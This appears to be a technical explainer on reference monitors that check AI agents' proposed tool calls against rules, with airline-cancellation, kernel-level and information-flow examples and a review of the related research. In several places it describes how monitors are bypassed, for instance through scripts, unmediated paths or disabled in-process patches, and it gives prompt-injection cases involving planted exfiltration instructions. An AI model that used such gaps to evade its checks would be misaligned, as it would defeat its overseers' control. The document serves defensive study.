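# Reference monitors for AI agents: checking proposed actions against rules and returning violations for re-planning

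## What a reference monitor is and where it sits in an AI agent

A reference monitor is a component of a computer system that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource and allows only those its rules permit. The idea comes from military computing in the early 1970s. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built versions of it for AI agents, in which a large language model decides what to do and ordinary software carries it out. The monitor sits between the model and that software, where it checks each action the model proposes and allows or refuses it. When it refuses, it can also return a reason so that the model can try something else.

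### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, has to read that text and carry out actions such as canceling a ticket or deleting a file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. One user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

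We call the model in this loop the planner. It receives only the input the harness gives it, and it affects the world only through the tool calls the harness executes. The monitor runs after the planner issues a tool call and before the harness executes it. At that point the call is only a proposed action, stored as data with a tool name and a few arguments, so a program can read it, look things up and decide whether it should go ahead.

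### A booking that should not be cancelled

Suppose a customer writes to an airline's service agent and asks to cancel a ticket, adding that he bought it this morning. The airline's policy lets anyone cancel within 24 hours of booking. After that, a ticket in the cheapest fare class with no insurance is not eligible. The airline's database gives a purchase date 13 days ago. (The case is adapted from a real test task, which SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a product demonstration, lists among those where the simulated customer puts pressure on the agent.)

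The planner has a tool for cancelling reservations. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes how such a tool may check that the reservation exists and then set its status to cancelled, without checking the fare, the date or the insurance. Such a tool is permissive, meaning that it carries out any well-formed call, including one the policy forbids. If the planner accepts the customer's story and issues the call, the tool cancels the reservation and returns no error. The planner then tells the customer that the cancellation is done, and anyone reading the transcript would think it had gone well.

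Silent failures like this are common, at least in weaker models. When Reddy and colleagues ran gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on airline tasks, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any tool raising an error. Some of these runs probably broke no rule, since an agent can also leave a database wrong by not making a change it should have made.

A self-enforcing tool checks calls against the policy. For example, the retail cancellation tool in the same family of tests verifies that the order is still pending and the reason is valid. A forbidden call changes nothing and returns an error, which at least signals to the planner that something is wrong.

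It is often right to make a tool enforce the rules itself instead of adding a monitor. Reddy and colleagues recommend either doing that or leaving out the monitor where the tool already enforces the rules. But the airline may rent its booking system from another company and be unable to change it, or human supervisors may use the same cancellation function to grant exceptions. Some rules also concern more than one call. For example, one of the rules Reddy and colleagues wrote requires the agent to read a record before changing it, and a tool that receives only its own arguments cannot check whether the agent has done so.

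With a monitor in place the example goes differently. The planner proposes the cancellation. Before the harness runs it, the monitor looks up the booking, finds the fare class, the missing insurance and the purchase date, and refuses. Reddy and colleagues define their version, which they call a gate, as a function

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

that writes nothing and consults no language model. The customer's claim about this morning is not among its inputs, so it makes no difference how persuasive he is. In place of a tool result the planner receives a violation message with the reason for the refusal. It can then re-plan, in this case by telling the customer that the ticket is not eligible. If the monitor allows the call, the call executes unchanged.

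### Anderson's reference monitor

The concept dates from October 1972, when James P. Anderson's consulting firm delivered the two-volume *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) to the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and many of them would be writing their own programs on it. The attacker Anderson considered was a "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes a program to reach data he has no right to. Guards and locked doors can't stop someone who already has legitimate access to the computer, so the defence had to sit in whatever controlled the execution of programs.

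Anderson's panel proposed the reference monitor, the idea that a system checks every reference a program makes against a table of permitted access. The panel took the table from a 1972 paper by G. Scott Graham and Peter Denning. It has users and programs down the side and files, devices and other programs along the top, and each cell lists the kinds of access the system permits, such as reading, writing or executing. Anderson used a separate term, "reference validation mechanism", for the hardware and software that do the checking, but "monitor" now usually covers both.

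The mechanism must meet three requirements. First, it must always be invoked. Security engineers call this complete mediation, and it takes some work to achieve in an agent with many ways to act. Second, it must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter the check can defeat it. Third, it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson set the size limit because otherwise nobody could know whether the mechanism met the other two requirements. He was unimpressed by the alternative of hiring experts to break in, because if they fail, the system's security is still unknown.

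The Honeywell 635, a commercial machine of the day that ran the GCOS III operating system, is an example of a system that fell short. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson cited successful break-ins as evidence that the system did not resist tampering.

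Anderson reasoned that any programs exempt from the check are part of the security apparatus and must be tamper-proof and verifiable. Computer scientists later called this apparatus the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software whose failure could break the security policy. For the airline, the base includes the monitor's code and rules, the harness that routes calls through the monitor, and the database that supplies the purchase date. If someone can edit the purchase date, the monitor will allow the forbidden cancellation even though it is working correctly. The planner is outside the base, so it can misbehave without breaking the policy. This is most of the design's appeal, because nobody knows how to verify a large language model in the way Anderson had in mind.

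The reference monitor concept was built for shared mainframes. I think the structure of the problem suggests that it carries over mostly well to AI agents, though the fit is loose in places.

 

Anderson's table lists who may use what. The airline's agent always has permission to use the cancellation tool, so the monitor has to check whether it may cancel this particular booking today. Its rules must therefore examine arguments and current data, which makes them longer and makes it somewhat harder to keep the monitor small, as required. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) also describes successful break-ins to systems whose makers had added security afterwards. An agent's monitor is usually added afterwards too, around a planner that another company trained, and can be defended only on the grounds that every action must pass through it. Anderson also assumes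 that something else has established each user's identity. The airline's monitor can determine that a booking is ineligible, but not whether the person asking is the one who made it.

Some designers use a second language model as the checker. It can meet the requirement of always being invoked, but not the requirement of being small enough to verify. Its resistance to tampering is also doubtful, because it may have to read text that an attacker wrote.

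### Other safeguards and the same booking

People often confuse monitors with five other safeguards, all of them useful, and all of which could let the airline's forbidden cancellation through.

The most familiar way to enforce rules is to put them in the prompt. The airline's policy is normally already there, but the planner still cancels the ticket because it applies the correct rule to a false date. Reddy and colleagues argue that better prompting cannot help here, since the planner is wrong about the facts, not the rule. That seems too strong, because the planner can look up the purchase date, and a firm instruction always to do so might well work, though they did not test it. But no prompt can guarantee compliance, which still depends on the planner applying every relevant rule before every change it makes.

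Safety training shapes the planner's general dispositions. It can make a model reluctant to help with a crime, but a man's request to cancel his own ticket does not look harmful, and the developer of a general model has little reason to train it on one airline's fare rules. Stronger models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they still make them. In the same airline tests, gpt-5.2, which is far more capable than gpt-4o-mini, had at least one action refused in 43 of 250 runs, although some of those refusals may have been mistaken.

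A sandbox is closer to a reference monitor. It confines a program to certain folders and network addresses, and the operating system that enforces those limits acts as a reference monitor in Anderson's sense. But its rules are about files and connections, and the airline's agent must be able to connect to the booking system to do its job. Once that connection is allowed, the sandbox can't tell a forbidden cancellation from a permitted one. A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the agent's built-in tool for running commands, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

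A filter on output text checks what the agent is about to tell the customer. By the time it checks "Your reservation is cancelled", the database has already changed, so the message is true as well as polite and harmless, and the filter lets it through.

The remaining option is for somebody to review a log afterwards. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, sorts checks on agents by whether they happen before, during or after execution, and a log review belongs to the last group. A reviewer who compares cancellations with purchase dates will catch this cancellation, but perhaps not until the next morning, when the airline has already paid the refund. The reviewer also needs the same rule and data as the monitor, since the log contains only a call that succeeded. Where an action is easy to reverse, a review may still be the better choice, because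 it never causes a false block, which is the refusal of something the policy permits.

### Three benchmarks

Experiments on monitors need tasks in which agents break rules, and three sets are common. In tau-bench, released in 2024, a language model plays a customer with a goal, and the agent under test has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a company's database. The original version covers a shop and an airline. Scoring compares the final database with the one a correct run would produce, and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information.

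*τ²-Bench* (tau2-bench; Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the retail and airline settings from the earlier version and adds a telecom company, where the customer also has tools and the agent must guide the customer through steps such as turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone. Its standard set has 50 airline tasks, 115 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks. The airline cancellation above comes from this benchmark.

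*SABER* (2025) found that labelling errors and underspecified tasks in tau-bench lowered scores, and it provided a corrected version. *J-tau* (2026) still reports tasks that have no solution or no single right answer. Scores from different versions are therefore hard to compare. Checking the final database also misses violations that don't change it, such as reading out a booking to someone without confirming their identity.

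*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a different danger, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in data the agent reads. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking). Pairing each task with each attacker's goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. Separate pieces of code check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as the judge, because an instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo.

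A monitor that does well on the airline tasks may not stop an agent from following a planted instruction. If the instruction gets the agent to send money to a stranger, the transfer may be in the right format and the account may hold enough to cover it. The transfer is wrong because the user never asked for it, and a rule that checks only the account and the amount cannot detect that.

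## Making sure every action reaches the monitor

A monitor can refuse only the actions that reach it. Complete mediation means that every action with consequences passes through the monitor before it takes effect. This is fairly easy to arrange for the airline's agent, which has a short list of tools and no other way to access the booking system. It is harder for coding agents, which usually have a tool that runs any command on a computer. One command can start a program that starts other programs, edits files and sends data over the network, but the harness handles all of that as a single tool call.

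Suppose a software project requires an agent to run the tests before committing (recording a change in the project's history). A monitor that inspects tool calls can refuse a call that asks for a commit before the tests have run. But if the project has a release script that ends with a commit, the agent can propose running that script, and nothing in the call's arguments mentions committing. The monitor can then miss the violation even if nobody intends harm.

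*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) states that its monitor, FORGE, guarantees that a forbidden action never executes if it intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts about each one. The guarantee therefore depends partly on where the monitor intercepts actions.

### Where the check can sit

The easiest place to intercept actions is in the agent's own software. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) patches the library that an agent program uses to query its model. When the model returns a tool call, the patched library holds it until a separate service has checked its name and arguments. Developers add two lines of code, and the check adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover calls the program makes without the patched library.

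A proxy checks calls between the agent and its tools. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes one that translates each call into an operation on a particular resource, such as updating one issue in a bug tracker. It can also strip protected fields from the reply before the planner receives it. A proxy gives complete mediation only if the agent cannot bypass it. In *Mandato* (2026), the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy's cryptographic identity, so the agent cannot connect to them directly. This secures the servers but does not control programs that the agent runs on its own machine.

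The service that receives the request can also check it, and every cancellation has to pass through the airline's booking system. But the credential the service receives shows only what the holder is allowed to do, not what task the agent has been given. Millstone and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise the issues in one engineering project, using a credential that lets it read many projects. If the agent tries to read a second project, the service has no basis for refusing.

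Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports a similar limit in the company's own systems. Its servers could not tell its desktop agent's requests from other clients' requests, so its engineers put a check inside the virtual machine that runs the agent's code, where software can tell which requests belong to the session. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats a gateway in front of the tools as an addition to the service's own authorization. That seems right, since the service's check still applies if the gateway fails.

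The lowest place to put the monitor on the agent's machine is the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program has to call the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to the network, so a check there applies to the release script as much as to a tool call. But the check works with file paths, program names and network addresses, which often reveal little about an action's purpose. Anthropic describes a case in which files left a sandbox and went to the wrong account on a permitted service. The network check allowed the transfer because it compared only the destination address, which was approved.

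*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) puts the whole agent in a virtual machine and the monitor outside it. Files, network requests and the user's terminal are the only ways out, so complete mediation follows from the isolation, without the agent's cooperation. The drawback is a limitation the paper calls a semantic gap: a rule can refer to a path, a destination or the data an operation carries, but not to "cancel a reservation" or the role of each argument. The monitor passes cases its rules can't settle to a language model or a person. The benchmark results don't properly measure this limitation, because AgentDojo simulates its tools and an adapter had to supply the monitor with named tool calls.

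*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can become an effect and compares eight arrangements for checking them, including one with no check. A gateway in front of the tools reliably checks between one and three of the paths, depending on how much traffic the deployment routes through it. Checks inside the harness cover the calls the harness dispatches, but they miss, for example, what a background process does after its tool call has ended. A kernel check can in principle observe everything except actions whose effects stay in the harness's own memory, including five paths that every other arrangement misses. In practice, it covers only the operations its developers have hooked. Most of these findings come from analysis, since the test workload exercised only four of the 15 paths.

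Claims of complete coverage deserve some suspicion. In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) built a gateway into the kernel of an experimental operating system and first reported that it checked all 123 paths. A recount found only 59 paths. The gateway checks 43 of them, another ten only read data or touch nothing that needs protection, and six reach protected resources without a check. Son disclosed this and withdrew the earlier figure. Son wrote the whole operating system and still miscounted, so a company that assembles an agent from other people's parts could probably make the same mistake.

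The monitor must also check each action before it runs. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, five of which can pause for human approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only the branch awaiting approval. Any other action the planner had issued in the same step went ahead while the person was still deciding, so a rejection came too late to prevent it. With live models driving unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. The flaw did not show up on ordinary tau-bench tasks because the models made their changes one at a time.

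Khan's remedy is a separate gate that must release each action before it executes. Every action still has to reach the gate, and Khan ranks the ways of ensuring that it does. The weakest is relying on developers to route each tool through the gate. A program that scans the code for calls they forgot to route is a little better. The strongest is a kernel restriction that lets the tool's process contact only the gate. This restriction covers network traffic, but shared files and communication between local programs need further restrictions.

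### How ActPlane works

In *ActPlane*, a Linux system released in June 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to get the coverage of a kernel check while losing less of the meaning. They have someone who knows the project, usually an agent, write rules about its actual commands and files, because most of the requirements they found in project instruction files depend on such local details.

A rule names a source, such as any process the agent starts, and a target operation, such as running a program, deleting a file or opening a connection. It can also set a condition about earlier events, and it includes a reason to pass on to the planner. The testing rule blocks a commit unless the test command has finished successfully since the last change to a source file. A compiler turns the rules into compact tables. Small programs inside the kernel check these tables whenever a process performs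 a hooked operation. The programs use eBPF, a Linux facility for adding code to the kernel without rewriting it.

When a rule matches, "block" denies the operation before it takes place, "kill" ends the process after the operation, and "notify" sends a message without preventing anything. Only "block" strictly meets the definition of complete mediation. Killing a commit program just after it starts may well prevent the commit, but killing a process after it has written to a file does not undo the write.

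Many rules concern a sequence of operations, so the kernel has to keep track of earlier ones. ActPlane does this by attaching labels to processes, files and network endpoints. Suppose a file of passwords carries a label. A process that reads the file acquires the label, any program that process starts inherits it, and any file either of them writes acquires it too. If a labelled process then tries to connect to an outside address, a rule can block the connection, however many steps separate the process from the original file.

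The kernel stores each object's labels as a single 64-bit number, so passing them on takes one simple operation. It never examines the data itself, so a label means only that information from the source may have reached the object. By default, labels stay on for the whole session. This preserves the history but can cause false blocks later, when too many harmless objects carry labels.

The last part of the design lets an agent add rules without weakening those it already has. Each group of processes belongs to a domain D, whose policy is

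policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D).

For instance, a main agent might confine a sub-agent to one folder by adding a local rule to the sub-agent's domain. The sub-agent can add further restrictions but cannot remove that one. A checker in the kernel examines each addition and rejects any that would change an inherited rule. It also rejects new labels that would satisfy an exception in an inherited rule, since these would weaken the rule too.

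### What the kernel position gains

To test the design, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real projects and had a coding agent produce five traces of realistic work for each, 190 in total. Two of the five traces comply with the rule. The other three break it, one directly through a tool call, one through a script and one behind an entry point that looks harmless. The researchers replayed each trace and let the agent under test continue for up to five more steps. A language model then judged the outcome correct if compliant work went ahead without interference, or if an agent that had broken a rule went on to comply.

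ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations in a comparison where three checks at the tool boundary each detected 34–40%. Those checks were a prompt filter, in which a language model judges each call; fixed text patterns; and information-flow control, which attaches labels to tool inputs and outputs.

| Check | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant traces wrongly blocked (of 76) |
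|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Tool-call patterns | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| Tool-level information-flow control | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

A repeat with a different model gave the same ranking, with 77.4% correct outcomes for ActPlane. But two-thirds of the violations in this test are deliberately indirect, and all the systems did about equally well on direct ones. The result is good evidence that tool-level checks miss indirect violations, though it doesn't show how often agents commit them in ordinary work. An agent with a few simple tools would gain much less from a kernel check. The share of correct outcomes also depends on whether the agent gets an explanation, since the same kernel engine scored only 53.7% without one.

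Most of ActPlane's remaining errors came from the rules. Some were too narrow and missed violations, and others were too broad, causing 17 of the 18 false blocks. Nearly a quarter of the compliant traces ended in a false block, which would be hard to tolerate in daily use. After the agent that wrote the rules revised them once, detection rose to 94.7%. That figure is optimistic because the agent had evidence from the missed traces before they were rerun.

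Monitoring causes only a small slowdown. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session and 6.5% to that of a Linux kernel build, which is much heavier work for the operating system. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%. No rule fired in these measurements, so they exclude the time an agent spends re-planning after a refusal.

A separate safety test used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that include a harmful request, such as leaking credentials or tampering with financial records. Before each run, a model wrote rules from the task description alone, and ActPlane loaded them where the agent could not weaken them. Without enforcement, 106 tasks ended unsafely. ActPlane prevented 78 (74%) of those outcomes, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had ended safely without it. The test somewhat favors the method because the model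 writing the rules can see the harmful request in the task description. It would not see an instruction planted in a document that the agent opens later.

In the other 28 cases no rule fired. The harm was in a chat message, the content of a file or a change inside another service, such as a database edit, none of which ActPlane's hooks could detect. The same is true of the airline's forbidden cancellation, since a kernel check, like a sandbox, detects only a permitted connection.

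Hempel and colleagues therefore call checks at the tool interface and at the system boundary complementary. The airline needs a check that can interpret a cancellation, and may need little else if its agent cannot run programs. A coding agent that can also deploy software or issue refunds needs both kinds of check.

### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

Even a monitor that receives every action can't protect against an agent that can switch it off. Son points out that many safety checks are libraries loaded into the agent's own process, where the agent's code can alter them like anything else in that process. The usual remedy is to run the monitor as a separate process with permissions the agent lacks. The code that intercepts actions must also be out of the agent's reach. In *AEGIS*, the checking service is separate, but the patch that sends calls to it runs inside the agent's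 program, so the protection fails if the agent's code disables the patch.

The rules need the same protection. In Millstone and colleagues' design, the agent cannot read, change or select its policy. The platform attaches the agent's identity to each call, outside the arguments the agent controls, so that an agent cannot escape its restrictions by giving another agent's name. The data owner sets the maximum permission, and whoever builds the agent can only narrow it. The credential for the underlying service stays behind the proxy.

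ActPlane's strong guarantee covers only the rules loaded before the agent starts. Rules that the agent writes later help when a cooperative agent makes mistakes, but they don't protect against a hijacked agent, which could write useless ones.

All these guarantees rest on assumptions. Hempel and colleagues assume that the monitored channels are the only ones, that the company supplying the model is not working with the attacker, and that the host computer and monitor function correctly. ActPlane assumes that nobody has compromised the kernel or gained the privilege needed to alter its eBPF programs. Palumbo and colleagues exclude policies that permit the agent to modify the monitor or its rules. For a coding agent with broad access to files, somebody has to make sure the policy forbids such changes.

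Anthropic's experience supports putting controls outside the agent's environment and using few custom components. Its desktop agent's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, and the two enforced from outside would still work if the agent gained full control of the machine. The widely used isolation software in its products proved dependable, and the part that failed was a proxy the company had written itself. Khan found two bugs while applying formal verification tools to the core of the approval gate.

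ActPlane's kernel engine has about 1,800 lines of code, short enough for a careful person to read. But it runs inside the Linux kernel, so the rest of that kernel has to be trustworthy too, and nobody can test all of it the way Anderson wanted. A virtual machine gives the agent a separate kernel, so a flaw in the agent's kernel doesn't necessarily expose the monitor, though the host and the isolation layer still have to be secure.

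## Which rules can be enforced by refusing actions

A monitor can receive every action, sit safely out of the agent's reach, and still be unable to enforce some rules. When the planner proposes an action, the monitor has the call itself, any data it can look up and a record of the run so far. It does not have the rest of the run. Rules differ in how much information they need:

| What the monitor must know | Example |
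|---|---|
| The call and the current state | Cancel an uninsured ticket in the cheapest fare class only within 24 hours of booking |
| Earlier events | Open a booking only after confirming the customer's identity |
| Where the data came from | Send no outside email that may draw on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file |
| What happens later | Confirm every refund by email |

A gate that reads only the call and the database, like the one Reddy and colleagues built, can enforce the cancellation rule. The identity rule also requires a record of the agent's earlier actions, because a request to open a booking looks the same whether or not the agent has confirmed who is asking. For the outside-email rule, the monitor must keep a record of what the agent has read and determine which parts could have influenced the message. The refund rule is harder to enforce because it depends on whether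 the agent will send the confirmation, which the monitor can't determine from stored data or past actions.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) treats a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, the run so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the run so far. It therefore can't stop an agent that has permission for both steps from reading a confidential database and then emailing a report to an outsider. Sometimes a monitor needs the runs of several agents to detect a violation. In a bank that separates advice from trading, an advisory agent that has read about a pending deal may delegate a task to a trading agent and get back related information that it should not hold alongside the deal data, even though neither agent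 has broken a rule alone. Even a complete record of both runs doesn't include later events, which the refund rule depends on.

### Safety properties

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. By definition, these mechanisms observe only the run so far. They don't analyse the program's code, and they have no information about what it might do next or would have done in other circumstances.

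Schneider showed that such a mechanism can enforce only policies that meet three conditions. Here σ is a run, σ[..i] is its first i steps, and τσ is a finite run τ followed by σ.

1. The policy judges each run on its own. A set of runs satisfies it exactly when every run σ in the set passes some test ok(σ).
2. Nothing can repair a failed run. If ok(τ) is false, then ok(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
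3. Every failure shows up after finitely many steps. If ok(σ) is false, then ok(σ[..i]) is false for some i.

The second condition is needed because the monitor can't force the program to continue. Suppose a run fails the test now but would pass if the program took one more step. The program might stop before taking that step, so the monitor has to prevent the failing run. That also prevents the longer run, which would have passed the test.

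Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which informally require that some bad thing never happens. Formally, a set Γ of permitted runs is a safety property if, for every run σ outside Γ,

there is an i such that σ[..i]ρ is outside Γ for every continuation ρ.

In other words, every forbidden run reaches a point after which it is past saving.

The identity rule is a safety property. If the agent opens a booking before confirming who the customer is, confirming it afterwards doesn't help. Schneider represents such rules as automata, simple machines with a set of states and a list of permitted moves between them. His smallest example forbids sending messages after reading a file, and the identity rule needs an automaton of the same size:

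```
               identity check succeeds
 UNCONFIRMED ---------------------------> CONFIRMED
   |     ^                                 |     ^
   +-----+                                 +-----+
 anything except                           anything
 opening a booking
```

The monitor starts in the unconfirmed state and follows an arrow at each step. No arrow from that state lets the agent open a booking, so the monitor refuses that action. The monitor moves to the confirmed state only if the identity check succeeds. If calling the check were enough, an agent could open a booking after a failed check. A real version also has to record which customer the check confirmed, or the agent could confirm one customer and then open another customer's bookings.

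The refund rule fails Schneider's second condition. A run that ends with an unconfirmed refund breaks the rule, but a later confirmation would repair it. The rule is a liveness property, meaning that every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. If a monitor that can only stop the agent refuses the refund, it also rules out the runs in which a confirmation would have followed, but if it allows the refund, the agent may stop without confirming it.

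Part of a rule like this may still be enforceable. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but it can't make the seller provide it. The airline could likewise require the confirmation to be the agent's next action after a refund. The monitor would then block every other action until the agent sends the confirmation, but the agent could still stop without sending it.

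A monitor that works by refusing actions can enforce a deadline only if it is measured in something the monitor can halt, such as the agent's steps. It can enforce "no more than ten steps without sending the customer a confirmation" by stopping the agent at the tenth step. It can't enforce the same rule with a limit of ten minutes, although that is also a safety property, because time keeps passing after the agent stops. Even the limit on steps does little for the customer, since a stopped agent never sends the confirmation.

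Schneider's monitors end the program, but an agent's monitor usually returns a violation message and lets the planner try again. Schneider considered this variant and found that a monitor that can either notify the program or terminate it enforces no additional policies. A monitor that could only notify would enforce fewer, because some rules leave the program no acceptable step to substitute. Violation messages may therefore help an agent finish its task, but they don't let a monitor enforce more kinds of rules.

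Schneider's result also explains why designers so often settle for rules that are too strict. A monitor for a strict rule enforces any looser rule that the strict one implies. But it also blocks actions that the looser rule would allow, and in the extreme case it permits nothing at all.

### Holding actions back

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) considers monitors that can do more than stop a program. It treats the monitor as an editor of the program's stream of actions. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, like Schneider's monitors. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add actions of its own, and an edit automaton can do both.

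Any monitor should be sound and transparent. It is sound if everything that takes effect obeys the rule. It is transparent if a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning. A monitor that refuses every action is sound but not transparent.

How much the extra powers help depends on whether the monitor may delay actions. If it must pass on each acceptable action before the program produces the next one, and the program could attempt any sequence of actions, edit automata enforce exactly the safety properties, the same as truncation automata. But if the monitor may hold actions back, an edit automaton can enforce any checkable property of finite runs. It suppresses everything until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then inserts all the actions it has been holding.

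Ligatti and colleagues work through the example of a market in which a buyer must pay for any apples he takes. When the buyer takes apples, the automaton withholds the action. If he pays next, it emits the taking and the payment together. If he does something else, it issues a warning and abandons the transaction, so officially he never took the apples.

The same method works for refunds, at least in principle. The monitor returns a success message to the agent but holds the refund until the agent proposes a confirmation email, then releases both. If the agent stops before then, the refund is not issued and the rule is not broken. The monitor could also send a standard confirmation itself, but this would result in a second email whenever the agent sends its own.

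*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the theory to programs that may run forever. For such programs, a monitor that holds actions back can enforce "infinite renewal properties", where an endless run is acceptable exactly when it obeys the rule at infinitely many points along the way. The rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit is one of these. The rule that a program must eventually release every resource it acquires is not, because the program can always acquire the next resource before releasing the last, so it may always be holding something. A busy refund desk follows the same pattern, although a monitor could reasonably treat each customer's refund as a separate transaction.

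For AI agents, the more serious limit is practical, because a monitor can hold back an action only if the program can continue without the real result. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't wait to see the reply to an email before allowing the email to be sent. Agents face this problem constantly, because the harness normally returns each tool's output before the model chooses its next step. If the confirmation has to quote the refund's transaction number, the monitor can't supply that number without making the refund.

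### Deciding at the point of no return

KAIROS, the monitor outside an agent's virtual machine, holds actions back wherever it can. Hempel and colleagues let it release an effect, refuse it or defer it. They argue that legitimate work and the first step of an attack often look alike, so a monitor that has to decide immediately will get many cases wrong. KAIROS can wait to decide until the effect is about to become irreversible.

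Suppose an agent setting up a code repository follows an online guide with instructions to add a pre-commit hook, a script that runs automatically before each commit. Refusing all such scripts would break many legitimate setups, but allowing this one might plant malicious code. KAIROS defers the write and lets the agent continue with a private copy of the files. When the agent commits, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address. The policy blocks that request, and the attempt is a good reason to discard the hook as well.

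KAIROS's options depend on the kind of effect an action has. It can stage a change to a file by applying it to a copy that only the agent can read. It can stall a request to an outside service and give the agent a stand-in result, provided the agent doesn't need the real one. If the agent does need the real result, as when it fetches a web page, KAIROS has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it. Ligatti and colleagues described the same limit for email.

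Everything the agent does after a deferral belongs to a speculative scope, which KAIROS later commits or discards as a whole. Discarding the scope restores the files but not the agent's context, which may still contain a placeholder result for an action that never happened, so KAIROS has to notify the agent.

A "decision oracle", by default a second language model, decides whether to allow deferred effects by comparing them with the user's task. It reads text that an attacker may have written to fool it. Hempel and colleagues limit the damage by letting it release only deferred effects, so it can't override the policy's refusals.

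On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases without a defence and in 2.7% with KAIROS. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with KAIROS, about the same as without it. A strict version that refused everything it couldn't confirm was allowed under the policy stopped roughly as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Deferral and the oracle together therefore have a large benefit, though the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. But deferral lowers task success when later steps depend on a held effect. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, those under attack kept 90% of their success rate if they continued past one held effect, but only 62% if they continued past two or more.

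### Rules about where data came from

Whether an email to an outside recipient is acceptable can depend on what influenced its text, but the tool call contains only the recipient and the text. Strictly speaking, no monitor of Schneider's kind can enforce a ban on information flow. Such a ban fails Schneider's first condition because whether a secret influenced a message depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. But a monitor can enforce a stricter safety property by refusing every message that the secret might have influenced.

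FORGE, which Palumbo and colleagues first released under the name PCAS, enforces rules of this kind. Its policies are in Datalog, a database language in which rules derive new facts from given ones. In the running example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outsider. The run has seven events:

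- v0: the system message configures the agent.
- v1: the user makes the request.
- v2: the agent calls for the vendor's document.
- v3: the document arrives, with the planted instruction in it.
- v4: the agent calls for a sensitive internal file.
- v5: the contents of that file arrive.
- v6: the agent proposes an email to an outside address.

FORGE keeps these events in a graph, with an edge from each event to any later one that may depend on it. When the agent proposes v6, the monitor has these facts, among others:

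```
UntrustedInput(v3)      DependsOn(v6, v5)
SensitiveInput(v5)      DependsOn(v6, v3)
ExternalSend(v6)
```

The policy has five rules. The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and".

```
Tainted(e)   ← UntrustedInput(e)
Tainted(e)   ← DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d)
HasSecret(e) ← SensitiveInput(e)
HasSecret(e) ← DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d)
Deny(a)      ← ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)
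```

The vendor's document is untrusted input, so the first rule gives Tainted(v3). The email depends on the document, so the second rule gives Tainted(v6). Likewise, the sensitive file gives HasSecret(v5) and then HasSecret(v6). The email now has both labels and is an external send, so the last rule derives Deny(v6) and the monitor refuses the action. If the agent had read only one of the two files, the email would lack one label and this policy would not deny it.

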